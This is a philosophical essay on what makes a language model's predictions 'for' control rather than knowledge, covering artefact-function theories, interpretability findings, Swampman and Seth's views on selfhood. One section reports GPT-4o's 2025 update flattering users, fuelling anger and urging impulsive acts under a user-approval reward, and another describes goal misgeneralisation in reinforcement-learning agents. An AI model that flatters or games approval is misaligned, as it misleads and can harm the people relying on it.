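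A further experiment by McKenzie and colleagues suggests why. They gave the same model the off-topic beginnings of answers but no longer added the unrelated feature. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% when the feature was active. About 95% of these restarts succeeded, compared with about half before. Reading the off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, without any mechanism that monitored the network's internal activity.

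This could still be regulation, because a model can correct an answer by reading what it has written so far, just as a thermostat measures the room's temperature without inspecting the boiler. The question in the prompt sets the topic, and if the answer drifts from that topic, the model's next words can bring the answer back.

Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain. With the unrelated feature active, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance when nothing came before them, 30.4 after on-topic text from an ordinary run, and 54.5 after the model's own restart. Recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. The rest may arise because the model's own correction is more helpful than text from an ordinary run, or because the restart activates other internal mechanisms.

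### Regulation as a means to prediction

The experiments give the following answers to the disturbance test.

| Result | What might stay steady | Disturbance | Part that opposes it | Without that part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy neurons | Match between confidence and accuracy | Repeated text | A neuron in the last layer | Entropy up to 70% lower |
| Self-repair | Logit of the preferred token | Removal of a layer or head | Later layers and normalisation | The logit loses the whole contribution |
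| Layer correction | Activity in certain directions | A push in those directions | The next layer | The whole push remains |
| Planned rhyme | Last word of the line | None | Not tested | A different last word if the plan is missing |
| Return to the topic | Relevance to the question | An unrelated feature | The model's response to its own text, and 26 features | About a quarter fewer recoveries without the features |

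Entropy neurons are the best candidate for regulation that training selected. Suppose the model's preferred token is right 90% of the time, and there is only one alternative. The model's average loss is about 0.47 if it is 99% confident, 0.33 if it is 90% confident, and 0.36 if it is 80% confident. Pre-training therefore favours a particular level of confidence, in this case 90%.

The pre-training loss depends partly on how a neuron affects the model's confidence, so training can select for that effect, even though the loss doesn't depend on what predictions do in the world. There is some evidence that training did select the entropy neurons. Developers usually add a penalty that shrinks weights unless they help reduce the loss, and these neurons kept unusually large weights.

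The selection-history and causal-role accounts can then agree that the neurons' function is to adjust confidence. They do this now, and training probably kept them because it improved the model's predictions. On Seth and Friston's account, the brain predicts blood pressure in order to regulate it, whereas the language model regulates its confidence in order to predict text. Its predictions need not regulate anything, so the existence of these neurons is no reason to call the predictions control-oriented.

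The two accounts differ on self-repair, in which later layers of a network compensate for damage to earlier ones. Those later layers have a causal-role function because they help the network keep working when researchers damage it. But McGrath and colleagues' model never had layers removed during training, so it is hard to see how training could have selected for repairing them. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break parts of a network, which would make repair useful. Rushing and Nanda think at least some of the repair is a by-product of other mechanisms.

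Layer correction has a clearer history. Patrawala and colleagues studied OLMo 7B, a model whose developers published versions from different stages of training. They found no consistent correction after 5% of pre-training, but it had begun to appear by 21% and then grew stronger. This suggests that correction helps to predict text, although it might also be a by-product of how transformers work.

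The selection history behind a model's return to the topic could include people's corrections in the pre-training text and post-training that rewarded relevant answers. McKenzie and colleagues trained a smaller model on examples of self-correction, and it restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. The training evidently taught the model to write like someone correcting a mistake without making it better at correcting mistakes.

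Researchers could separate these possibilities by running the same disturbance test on versions of a model saved before and after each stage of training. Suppose the model started returning to the topic only after training that rewarded relevance, and did so through parts that this training had changed. That would be much stronger evidence of a control function than the finished model's behaviour alone.

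## Weighing designers' intentions and deployment use

Suppose a firm finishes training a language model in March and freezes its weights. In October, the owner of a building connects the model to her boiler, which leaves the weights unchanged. An engineer could study every feature inside the model without learning about this connection. Is the model's purpose now to keep the bedrooms at 20 °C?

The answer depends on how artefacts, things people make for a purpose, get their functions. Philosophers have attributed these functions to designers' intentions, users' plans and the reasons people keep making things of the same kind.

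### Designers' intentions

Neander gave separate accounts of function for organs and artefacts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, she thought an artefact has a function if a designer selects it in the belief or hope that it will have the desired effect. Someone who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel that function. By the same reasoning, the owner gives the model a control function as soon as she connects it, even if it turns out to control the heating very badly.

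This approach handles inventions well, because the first zip could be for fastening clothes before anyone had copied it. But it makes functions very easy to acquire. If every passing use creates a function, it is hard to explain why a shoe used to drive in a nail isn't a hammer.

Designers and users may also intend different things. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it wants ChatGPT to help people "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". Choosing how high to set a boiler is arguably a decision, though OpenAI doesn't mention heating. We can't use a purpose this broad to classify any particular prediction as epistemic or control-oriented.

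Intentions play a smaller part in Millikan's theory, but they matter for a completely new device, which isn't copied from earlier ones. The inventor's intention has its own function, which is to bring about what the inventor intends. The device gets a derived proper function from that intention, even if it never works.

The owner of the heated building intended to keep the bedrooms at 20 °C, and that intention produced the wiring, the script and the prompt. Together they therefore have the derived function of keeping the bedrooms at that temperature, and plausibly so do the settings that the model writes in response to her prompt. It is harder to attribute this function to the model's weights, because they existed before she had the idea, just as the steel in a can opener may have been made by people who weren't thinking about cans.

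### Users' plans

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start from what people do with artefacts. A use plan is a series of actions, including actions with particular objects, that someone takes to pursue a goal. The plan for making coffee, for example, includes putting water in the pot and filling the filter. On their view, designing something mainly means devising such a plan and passing it on.

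Houkes and Vermaas define when someone is justified in ascribing a function to an item, relative to a plan. In simplified form, there are three conditions:

- she believes that the item has a certain capacity, and that the plan achieves its goal partly because of it,
- she can justify these beliefs, and
- she has passed on the plan and the beliefs to other people, or has received them from the designer.

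The owner meets the first condition if she thinks the model can choose sensible settings, and a trial week in January might satisfy the second. The third rules out an owner who invents the arrangement and never tells anyone. This seems odd, since her bedrooms would be just as warm, but she could meet the condition by explaining the system to the caretaker.

The third condition makes more sense as a step towards what Houkes and Vermaas call proper use. A use is proper when society has institutionalised the plan for it, typically because recognised designers devised the plan and told people about it. People open paint tins with screwdrivers, but that isn't a screwdriver's proper use. Heating might become a proper use of the model if the firm published instructions for it.

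ChatGPT may have gone through a change of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This use had not been a primary focus for OpenAI, which recognised it only after it had grown and then planned to make it a bigger part of its safety work.

One object can also have different functions relative to different plans. An aspirin tablet is a painkiller when someone takes it for a headache and a blood thinner when someone takes it to prevent clots. Similarly, one set of weights could have a different function for each customer.

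Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Office-in-the-Loop*, tried a similar plan in a working office. Their system sent a generative AI model readings from temperature and occupancy sensors, workers' feedback on their comfort, and records of earlier conditions. The model predicted the best set points for the heating and air conditioning. Compared with the baseline, energy use fell by up to 48% and comfort improved by up to 26%.

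The model's outputs directed the heating and cooling equipment, which regulated the temperature. The model may also have regulated the workers' comfort, since a complaint could lead it to choose a set point that ended the complaint. An average improvement in comfort doesn't prove this. Better evidence would come from a disturbance test that compared workers' comfort during a crowded meeting under the model's set point and under a fixed one. The energy savings, like a lower gas bill, don't involve a target.

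The workers' feedback reached the model through its prompt, which doesn't change the weights. Their comfort could therefore affect the next set point but not what the network had been selected for. The researchers also met the conditions on justification and communication by publishing their method and results. There is fairly good evidence that the model had a use function in that office, but nothing in this loop gave it a new selected function.

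### Play-Doh, WD-40 and aspirin

The philosopher Beth Preston gives intentions no special role. She recognises proper functions, which depend on reproduction as in Millikan's theory, and system functions, which are Cummins's causal-role functions. People keep making plates because plates hold food, so holding food is a plate's proper function. A plate under a potted plant has the system function of catching water. The frozen model is like that second plate. It helps to warm the bedrooms from the first cold night, but nobody made or copied it because it does so.

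Fertility charms are a problem for this view. People keep making them for an effect they never have, yet it would be strange to deny that they are for fertility. A firm might sell hundreds of heating models that work no better than the thermostats they replaced. The models would sell because of what buyers believed about them, not because they kept bedrooms warm. On Preston's account, they would have no proper function of control, even though everyone involved intended them to have one.

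Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* combines reproduction with intention. An effect is a paradigm function of an artefact if people have reproduced things of that type partly because such things had that effect, and someone with control over the artefact designs, makes or intends to use it for that effect. Either condition alone is enough for a marginal function. The person must have some control because someone doesn't give the Eiffel Tower a function merely by deciding in their living room that it is a huge bird's nest.

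The owner controls how her building uses the model, so she gives the model a marginal control function by connecting it. The function would become a paradigm case if the firm continued to produce such models because they kept buildings warm.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, set a stricter standard, under which a new use changes what a product is only if it also guides the product's development. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy, added colours and made moulds for it. WD-40's developers designed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company seems to have kept the basic formula. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that WD-40 is still only a water displacer.

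They argue in the same way that a language model is more than a number cruncher, because training adjusted its arithmetic to predict words, and more than a next-word predictor, because post-training adjusted it to answer questions and give advice. The frozen model in the heated building resembles WD-40, since nobody has adjusted it for heating.

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that token prediction can't explain some differences between models. A model that answers questions about baseball and one that gives baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only the first is good on baseball. To explain that, we have to describe what each has learned about how larger stretches of text fit together. This is a good reason not to describe models only in terms of tokens. But these abilities don't give the frozen model a heating function, because it had the same ones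 before October.

Some artefacts seem to have changed function without being redesigned. Houkes and Vermaas mention plate armour, whose new uses have replaced the old one. A suit of armour on a staircase is for show, though nobody has reshaped it since someone last fought in it. Grzankowski and colleagues could reply that it is still armour, which people use as decoration. But that settles what kind of thing it is, while our question is what it is for.

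Aspirin is a harder case for them. People take a lower daily dose to prevent clots, which could count as an adjustment, but the drug is the same. Few doctors would say that aspirin is only a painkiller that people happen to take for their hearts.

Manufacturers now make both aspirin and Play-Doh partly because of their new uses, and the same may be true of WD-40. If nine in ten cans went to people with squeaky hinges, and the company would stop making WD-40 without those customers, lubrication would help explain why shops still sell it. The company might also have left the formula alone because it lubricates so well. Selection can maintain something without changing it, as Godfrey-Smith's modern history theory allows. On Preston's account or Artiga's, WD-40 would then be for lubricating as well.

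Grzankowski and colleagues are right that use alone is not enough to give a model a control function, but they are wrong to require redesign as well. The use has to help explain why the product is still around, and redesign is good evidence that it does. One owner using the model to control heating won't affect whether the firm keeps running it. But if fees from a thousand heated buildings kept the model on the firm's servers, it would have a fair claim to a control function, even if none of its weights had changed.

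### How deployment becomes selection

Use can affect which models persist. A firm can train on users' ratings, which changes the weights. It can also try out different versions on users and keep the one that does best, or build what people liked about one model into the next. Customers can select models too. If the owner tries three models for a week each and chooses the one that kept the bedroom temperatures steadiest, that effect explains why the model is running her boiler, though not why its weights exist.

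Trying out versions on users also fits Garson's revised definition better than gradient descent does, because the versions are individuals of the same type and each conversation goes to only one of them.

GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, was subject to most of these kinds of selection. When OpenAI trained an update to it, the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

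Users' opinions therefore affected the weights through the reward, and also influenced which version OpenAI released. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it was selecting again, this time based on how the model behaved once people were using it.

The designers' intentions and the selection history may support different conclusions about flattery. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged flattery, so flattery was a malfunction by the designers' standards. But if flattering answers survived training because they earned more approval, they were selected for winning approval, whatever the designers wanted. Artiga's theory allows for unintended functions like this. For example, people may keep making totem poles because the poles strengthen their group's identity, even if no one intends that effect.

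It isn't clear how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI initially assessed that several changes had looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In any case, the reward had no target level of approval, so this was not selection for control.

GPT-4o's later history is a clearer case of a firm keeping a model because of how people used it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, according to release notes that Willison (2025) quotes. Users protested, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying customers could keep it. He added that the company would consider how many people were using it in deciding when to retire it (Fortune, 2026).

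OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had wanted more time to move their creative work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. By late January 2026, only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February.

If keeping something for its effect is enough to give it a selected function, GPT-4o's warmth had one during those extra months, even though OpenAI didn't need to change the model's weights to restore access. OpenAI also used the same feedback to adjust the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, much as Play-Doh's manufacturer added colours.

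We can infer little from these events about uses outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that the retired models remained available through the API, the service that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models. If the owner had been running her boiler on GPT-4o through the API, ChatGPT users' affection for the model would not explain why the model was still there.

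### Purposes inherited from language

A model's outputs might also get a purpose from the language they are in. Grindrod argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a language model's outputs get their meaning this way, because they belong to a public language that people have already made meaningful. In Grindrod's view, this distinguishes them from an ant's track in the sand that happens to spell out a sentence, since the ant has not used the sentence meaningfully.

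Grindrod relies partly on Millikan's account of language, in which people copy earlier uses of words and sentence forms, and keep doing so because both speakers and hearers benefit. Statements persist because they give hearers true beliefs, and commands because they get hearers to comply. A language model learns from an enormous record of such uses, so these functions partly explain the words it produces. Grindrod admits that they explain a model's words differently from a person's, but he thinks the words can be meaningful even if the model intends nothing by them.

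Grindrod's argument is only about meaning, but texts could inherit some purposes in a similar way. People write heating schedules, and copy old ones, because the schedules keep buildings warm. If a model has learned to write schedules from such examples, its schedules belong to a type of text that has this function, just as a printed recipe is for cooking even if the printer never cooks. A schedule could then have a control function before anyone connects the model to a boiler.

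The weights would not share the schedule's function of controlling the heating, just as a typewriter doesn't acquire that function when someone types the schedule on it. The schedule's function also depends on the kind of text it appears in. In a detective story, the same schedule might be there to show that the butler was lying about the cold.

An output can also serve control without inheriting anything from a public language. If the owner tells the model to write "Q7" for a high boiler setting and "Q3" for a low one, and changes the script to match, the bedrooms stay just as warm, even though nobody has used these codes for heating before. The codes get their purpose from her plan. Even an ordinary command such as "set the boiler to 60" inherits from public language only the function of getting someone to comply, and whether complying helps keep the bedrooms at 20 °C depends on the building.

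### A checklist for deployment facts

| Deployment fact | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The firm says what the model is for | What the designers intend | What training favoured, or what the model does |
| Instructions tell people how to heat a building with it | That there is a use plan, and what counts as success | That the plan works |
| The model's outputs reach the boiler | That someone uses the model to set the heating | That the outputs keep the bedrooms steady |
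| The bedrooms return to 20 °C after a disturbance, but only with the model's outputs | That the outputs contribute to control in this building | That training selected them for control, or that anything inside the network regulates |
| Users' ratings enter the reward | That use can change the weights | Which features changed because of the ratings, or that the model regulates anything |
| The firm keeps or restores a version because of an effect it has on users | Why that version is still available | Why the model first had that effect |
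| Many people choose the model | That there is demand for it | What they use it for |

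## Deciding when the answers disagree

Nobody selected the weather box for keeping bedrooms warm, but it helps keep them warm as soon as a household wires it to a boiler. The tests for selected functions and for causal-role functions then give different results, though neither test has failed.

The table shows whether the predictions in each of seven cases are for control under each account. Its entries depend on the assumptions that the signals descending to the body's reflexes really are predictions and that the firm kept the weather box's software because customers liked accurate forecasts on their displays.

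| Case | Selected function | Causal-role function | Organisational function | Use function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's model of the body | Probably | Yes | Yes | None, since nobody employs it |
| An accidental duplicate of that brain and body | Not at first | Yes | Yes | None, since nobody employs it |
| A weather box connected to a display | No | No | No | No |
| The same box, newly wired to a boiler | No | Yes | No | Yes |
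| A language model after pre-training only | No | Not until its predictions help to steady something | No | Not until someone employs it for that |
| An assistant after post-training | Only if rewards favoured keeping something near a target | Depends on the conversation | No | Depends on the user |
| A frozen language model running a heating system | Not for the weights | Yes, if it passes the disturbance test | No | Yes |

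### Having a function and functioning as something

In *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, Griffiths (1993) distinguishes having a function from merely functioning as something. A lump of dirt stuck in a pipe may let water through in only one direction. An engineer can treat the dirt as a one-way valve to explain how the pipe controls the flow. But unlike the valves in our veins, the dirt is not there because it controls the flow.

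The newly wired box is like the dirt in some ways. It functions as part of a heating control, but that doesn't explain why the firm made it. Unlike the dirt, it is where it is because somebody wanted it to do that job, so the table lists it as having a use function.

Causal role and use can also differ. If a software fault makes the boiler's controller ignore the forecasts, the household is still using them to keep the bedroom temperatures steady, but they contribute nothing to that. We can adapt an example of Philip Kitcher's, which Godfrey-Smith (1993) discusses in *Functions*, to show the opposite case. A screw falls into a machine and happens to make a connection that the machine needed and its designer had overlooked. Suppose a loose screw in the first house connects the display's cable to the boiler. The forecasts might then keep the bedroom temperatures steady for years without anyone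 knowing. They would have control as a causal-role function but not as a use function.

The assistant's row varies with the conversation. Someone who asks it every evening how high to set the heating, and reports back each morning on how cold the bedroom got, is using it for control, but someone who asks it once for the capital of Poland is not.

On the organisational account, the frozen model differs from the accidental duplicate because warm bedrooms do nothing to maintain the model's weights, while the duplicate's body keeps his brain alive.

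### Swampman

The duplicate is Swampman, whom Mann and Pain borrowed from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. In Davidson's original 1987 story, lightning destroys his body and, by pure coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. Swampman goes to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends and write philosophy articles, and nobody notices anything odd.

Davidson thought that Swampman could not really recognise anyone, since he had never met them, and that he meant nothing by the sounds he made. Millikan had described a similar double in 1984 and denied that it would have beliefs, hopes or fears. Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) explains that Davidson's main reason was the replica's lack of a personal past, while hers was its lack of an evolutionary one. Her reason matters more for predictions about the body. A newborn baby has hardly any personal past either,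 but evolution has shaped the mechanisms that keep it warm.

Millikan accepts that Swampman's organs have no selected functions, and she also concludes that he doesn't think. She writes that his organs work properly or improperly only relative to an observer's interests, so if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking.

Millikan's argument is about what makes things belong to the same kind. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs inherit their genes from a common stock and selection keeps removing harmful changes. Human beings resemble one another for the same sort of reason, but Swampman resembles Davidson because the two have the same inner structure. We can infer that Davidson salivates from the fact that humans do, and that Swampman salivates from the fact that Davidson does. These inferences rest on different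 grounds, and she thinks no single empirical science could cover both Swampman and the rest of us.

This may be true of human psychology, but it is harder to believe of regulation, because control theory already covers both thermostats and people, which don't share ancestors or have similar internal structure.

Fred Dretske defended the same conclusion with an example about his old Toyota Tercel, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a replica of the car, but the needle on what looks like its fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Dretske argues that we have no basis for calling the gauge broken, even if we're inclined to, because nobody designed it to show anything. He thinks we should revise our intuitions about Swampman's thoughts in the same way.

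The comparison is less convincing for the body. Imagine another Swampman, whose brain holds its blood-pressure prediction at 60 instead of 90, so that he faints whenever he stands up. By Dretske's reasoning, nothing in him is faulty. But fainting threatens his survival, whereas a stuck needle does the car no harm. The organisational account can explain this difference, because the blood-pressure mechanism is failing to maintain the body that maintains it.

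The original Swampman also regulates his temperature. He climbs out of the water cold, shivers, and warms up to about 37 °C. If someone blocked the signals from his brain to his muscles, he would stay cold longer. He could pass the disturbance test within an hour of coming into existence.

Millikan can accept all of this. She can say that Swampman's shivering functions as temperature control, just as the dirt functions as a valve, without being *for* temperature control. His shivering shows that a system can regulate something without any history of selection. Whether we should call that regulation a function is a separate question.

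### A model of a kitchen sink

*Teleosemantics and Swampman* defends the historical view, but one of its examples helps the case for current causal role. Someone has a model of a kitchen sink whose parts move together as the real taps and water do. If she knows how far the taps are open, she can set the model's taps to match and read off the water temperature. If she wants a certain temperature, she can set it in the model and read off how far to turn the taps.

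The paper suggests that the brain uses its internal models both to track the world and to guide action. When a model is tracking the world, the senses supply some of its values and it fills in the rest. When it is guiding action, it is partly cut off from the senses and works backwards from a need. In Davidson, the model is supposed to match how things are when it tracks the world, and how they ought to be when it guides action.

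The paper holds that nothing in Swampman is supposed to match anything. His model of Davidson's house is accurate by luck, like a rock that happens to have the house's shape. But his brain has the same wiring as Davidson's, so it still switches between tracking and guiding. We can therefore tell which of his predictions serve control by looking at what goes into the model and what acts on the result. History would add a standard for saying that a prediction had failed.

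*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes a possible compromise, in which a structure can have content, regardless of how it first arose, if something that gives it a function explains why it is *still* there. Mann and Pain's argument that Swampman slowly gains functions has a similar result. If Swampman's reflexes save him from a fatal fall on his first morning, they are still there in the afternoon partly because of what they did. On this view, the table's "not at first" might mean a few hours.

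*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a blog post with almost the same title as the paper about the sink, treats the question as a choice. Its author would be mostly content to deny that Swampman's thoughts refer to anything, because the case requires a "thermodynamic miracle". That is reasonable for Swampman, but the newly wired weather box raises the same problem without a miracle, because it can do the job on its first night with no history of having done it.

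### Two kinds of explanation

One response is to accept both notions of function. Godfrey-Smith argued in 1993 that selected functions and causal-role functions belong to different explanations. Myelin, the fatty sheath around some nerve fibres, helps signals travel quickly over long distances. A biologist might mention this same function to answer two different questions: why animals have myelin, and how the brain performs some complicated task.

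Sometimes a thing's causal-role function conflicts with the function it was selected for. Suppose a stretch of DNA normally limits how often a cell divides, and a mutation in it produces a tumour. The mutated DNA has the causal-role function of promoting growth, relative to the tumour's ability to grow. It is malfunctioning when judged by its selection history. Godfrey-Smith thinks that both statements are correct and that a single definition of function would hide the difference.

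His other example looks like regulation. Fruit flies grow faster in warm places and end up smaller, which seems to be an unavoidable result of their chemistry. Small flies dry out more easily. Where one Middle Eastern population lives, the hot areas are also humid, so flies in dry places grow large, as they need to. Around Puerto Rico, the dry areas are warmer, so the same chemistry makes flies small where they most need to be large. Godfrey-Smith concludes that the chemistry has a causal role in both places, but that adjusting size to dryness is not its selected function in either, and that the Middle Eastern flies benefit by luck.

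Millikan, in *Biofunctions*, also accepts both notions, which she calls two paradigms. One explains why a part is there and the other how the system works. She sees no point in arguing about which is *the* correct analysis of function.

Griffiths connects the two notions by treating a trait's selected functions as the causal-role functions it had in helping earlier animals survive and reproduce. An engineer could study the weather box in a similar way, by asking what its forecasts contributed when the firm decided to keep the software and what they contribute tonight.

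Shaw (2016), in *Pluralism, Pragmatism and Functional Explanations*, complains that philosophers of biology often speak of pluralism but have said little about what it means. A more practical objection is that pluralism avoids the question when a decision requires a single answer. Suppose the bedrooms freeze after the box fails, and the household's insurance covers faults in "heating controls". The insurer can't settle the claim by saying that the box is a heating control in one sense and not in another.

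A pluralist can answer that the insurer should decide which sense the policy needs. Millikan recalls William James's story of a camper who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps its belly towards him. Whether he has gone round the squirrel depends on what we mean by "round". But if he were trailing a rope and we wanted to know whether the rope encircled the squirrel, only one meaning would be relevant. Likewise, if the policy is meant to cover whatever keeps the house warm, the box's present role matters more than the firm's reasons for making it.

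This works as long as we know what the decision is for, but less well for questions such as whether a creature has experiences, because the answer shouldn't depend on our interests.

### Judging errors

Selected functions have a clear advantage for judging whether a prediction has gone wrong, because an item's history sets a standard that the item can fail to meet. This standard applies even to a broken box that nobody relies on.

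Millikan and Godfrey-Smith disagree about whether causal roles can also supply a standard. Millikan points out that a causal-role analysis only describes what a system is disposed to do under certain conditions. A washing machine can clean clothes and rattle the dishes in the cupboard, and we can't tell from the machine itself which of these to count as success. Godfrey-Smith thinks we can get a standard by comparing one part with others of its type, as Dong and Piccinini do with hearts.

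Comparing a heart with other hearts is useful, since most of them work. Comparing copies of a language model is less useful, because a firm may run thousands of them with the same weights. If one copy gives a false answer because of a flaw in those weights, the others have the flaw too. We need a standard from outside the copies, such as what training rewarded or what the firm promised.

Selection history may still be the wrong standard for a particular user. A household that likes its forecasts a degree too cold may ask whether to replace the box, and its own heating plan is then the better standard. An engineer who wants to know why the box differs from what the firm selected should use the history.

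### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Selected functions are a much poorer guide to what a system will do next. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right.

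The researchers then put the coin in other places. The program still avoided the obstacles, but it often went straight past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Missing the coin is a mistake because the program was rewarded in training for reaching the coin, not the wall behind it. But someone who relied on this history would have expected the program to fetch the coin. Predicting the mistake required knowing which features of the level the program was responding to. Putting the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

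In another game, the program was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers provided more keys than chests, the program kept collecting keys it didn't need. It had learned to pursue keys themselves, though they were useful only for opening chests.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a similar failure in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals*. Their program had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program followed it anyway and kept losing reward.

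Mini, Grietzer and colleagues later looked for the mechanism in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied a network that had learned to guide a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. The researchers found eleven channels, or groups of internal values, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing these values, they could partly control where the mouse went.

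Suppose a firm rewards a heating model for keeping bedrooms at 20 °C, but trains it only in winters when January is cold. The model might learn to turn the boiler up in January whatever the thermometer shows. Its selected function could still be control, but it would overheat the bedrooms in the first mild January. An engineer could discover this in advance by changing the input date while keeping the temperature readings the same.

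But she would need a reason to try changing the date, which the training record could supply. In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level always appeared together during training, so it was worth testing them separately. The training history can suggest which conditions to test, and the mechanism then shows what the system does in them.

### Which function the claim about selfhood needs

Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and his proposal about selfhood gives the brain's regulation of the body a central role. If the function of the brain's predictions about the body is to regulate it, we can ask which kind of function could affect experience.

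Many philosophers find it plausible that what someone experiences at a given moment depends only on their physical state at that moment. If so, Swampman feels chilly and embodied as soon as he comes out of the water, because Davidson would have felt that way in the same state. The feeling then can't require an evolutionary history of regulation, though such a history may explain why there are creatures that have the feeling. This favours a causal-role or organisational reading of Seth's claim.

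The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty for historical theories of content. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red. That seeming appears to be about something, and so to have content, which these theories say he lacks. Dretske avoided the problem by making experience depend on content, so that Swampman has neither. *Intentionality and Qualia* also argues that physical twins can differ in how things look to them, because experience depends partly on context. A historical theorist could instead accept that Swampman has the seeming but deny that it can be true or false.

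Papineau (2022) argues that selection history is part of what mental representation is. Defenders of this view often extend Millikan's comparison between functions and water. A liquid may look and taste like water without being water, and Swampman's inner states may similarly only resemble representations. I find this a reasonable defence of a theory of representation but less persuasive for feelings, because it is hard to see how someone who seems to himself to be in pain could fail to be in pain.

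Seth explains how experiences feel partly by what the predictions behind them are about, so he can't simply ignore content. If those predictions have content only because of their history, how the experiences feel may depend on history too. He could avoid this by identifying what the predictions are about from their present role, as we can with the model of the sink.

But a causal role alone seems too little for Seth's purposes, because a frozen language model running a boiler and the forecasts in a weather box can both have the causal-role function of control. The organisational account excludes both and includes Swampman, whose body maintains the brain that regulates it. It also fits Seth's emphasis on life better than the other accounts.

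But an organisational function isn't sufficient for experience either. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* quotes a commentary by Matthias Michel, who observes that we keep breathing under general anaesthesia. Stephen Fleming and Nicholas Shea add that all organisms maintain themselves, and that prediction may be common throughout the brain. The organisational account may identify the right kind of function for Seth's claim, but he still needs to explain what distinguishes regulation we feel from regulation we don't.

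### Godfrey-Smith's spider and coral

In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) questions whether prediction should be so central. He welcomes Seth's attention to living things and accepts that perception in complex animals may work by prediction. He criticizes the more ambitious theory that everything an animal does serves to reduce surprise in its senses.

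An old objection to that theory is that an animal could make its sensations very predictable by staying in a dark room. In *Being You* (2021), Seth replied that organisms must let some things change to keep others the same, so they have to leave the room. An animal that never left would starve, for instance.

Godfrey-Smith's example is a male funnel-web spider, which can survive in its den for decades by ambushing passing prey. But no female will come to it, so a male that never leaves has no offspring. Leaving is risky and does not help the spider keep anything the same.

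Godfrey-Smith also describes corals that release their eggs and sperm into the sea, which succeeds only if others of the same species do so at the same time. A coral never detects whether its timing was right, so the function of good timing can't be to make its later sensations more predictable. Godfrey-Smith objects that "prediction" becomes only a metaphor if we say that the population "registers" the result when genes for good timing spread.

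Seth has published a response to his commentators, *The Stuff Matters*. His earlier reply, in *Being You*, doesn't deal with the spider, since reproduction isn't a matter of keeping the spider's own body stable. But his claim about selfhood doesn't require the ambitious theory. The spider's predictions about its body could regulate its blood pressure and give it some feeling of being a body even if the purpose of its journey is neither prediction nor regulation.

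Godfrey-Smith concludes that perception and prediction serve action, not the other way round. This fits Seth's view that predictions about the body are there to help control it. But a prediction can serve action without serving control. If the spider predicts where a female is likely to be and walks there, the prediction is for reaching her, and the spider isn't trying to keep any variable near a target.
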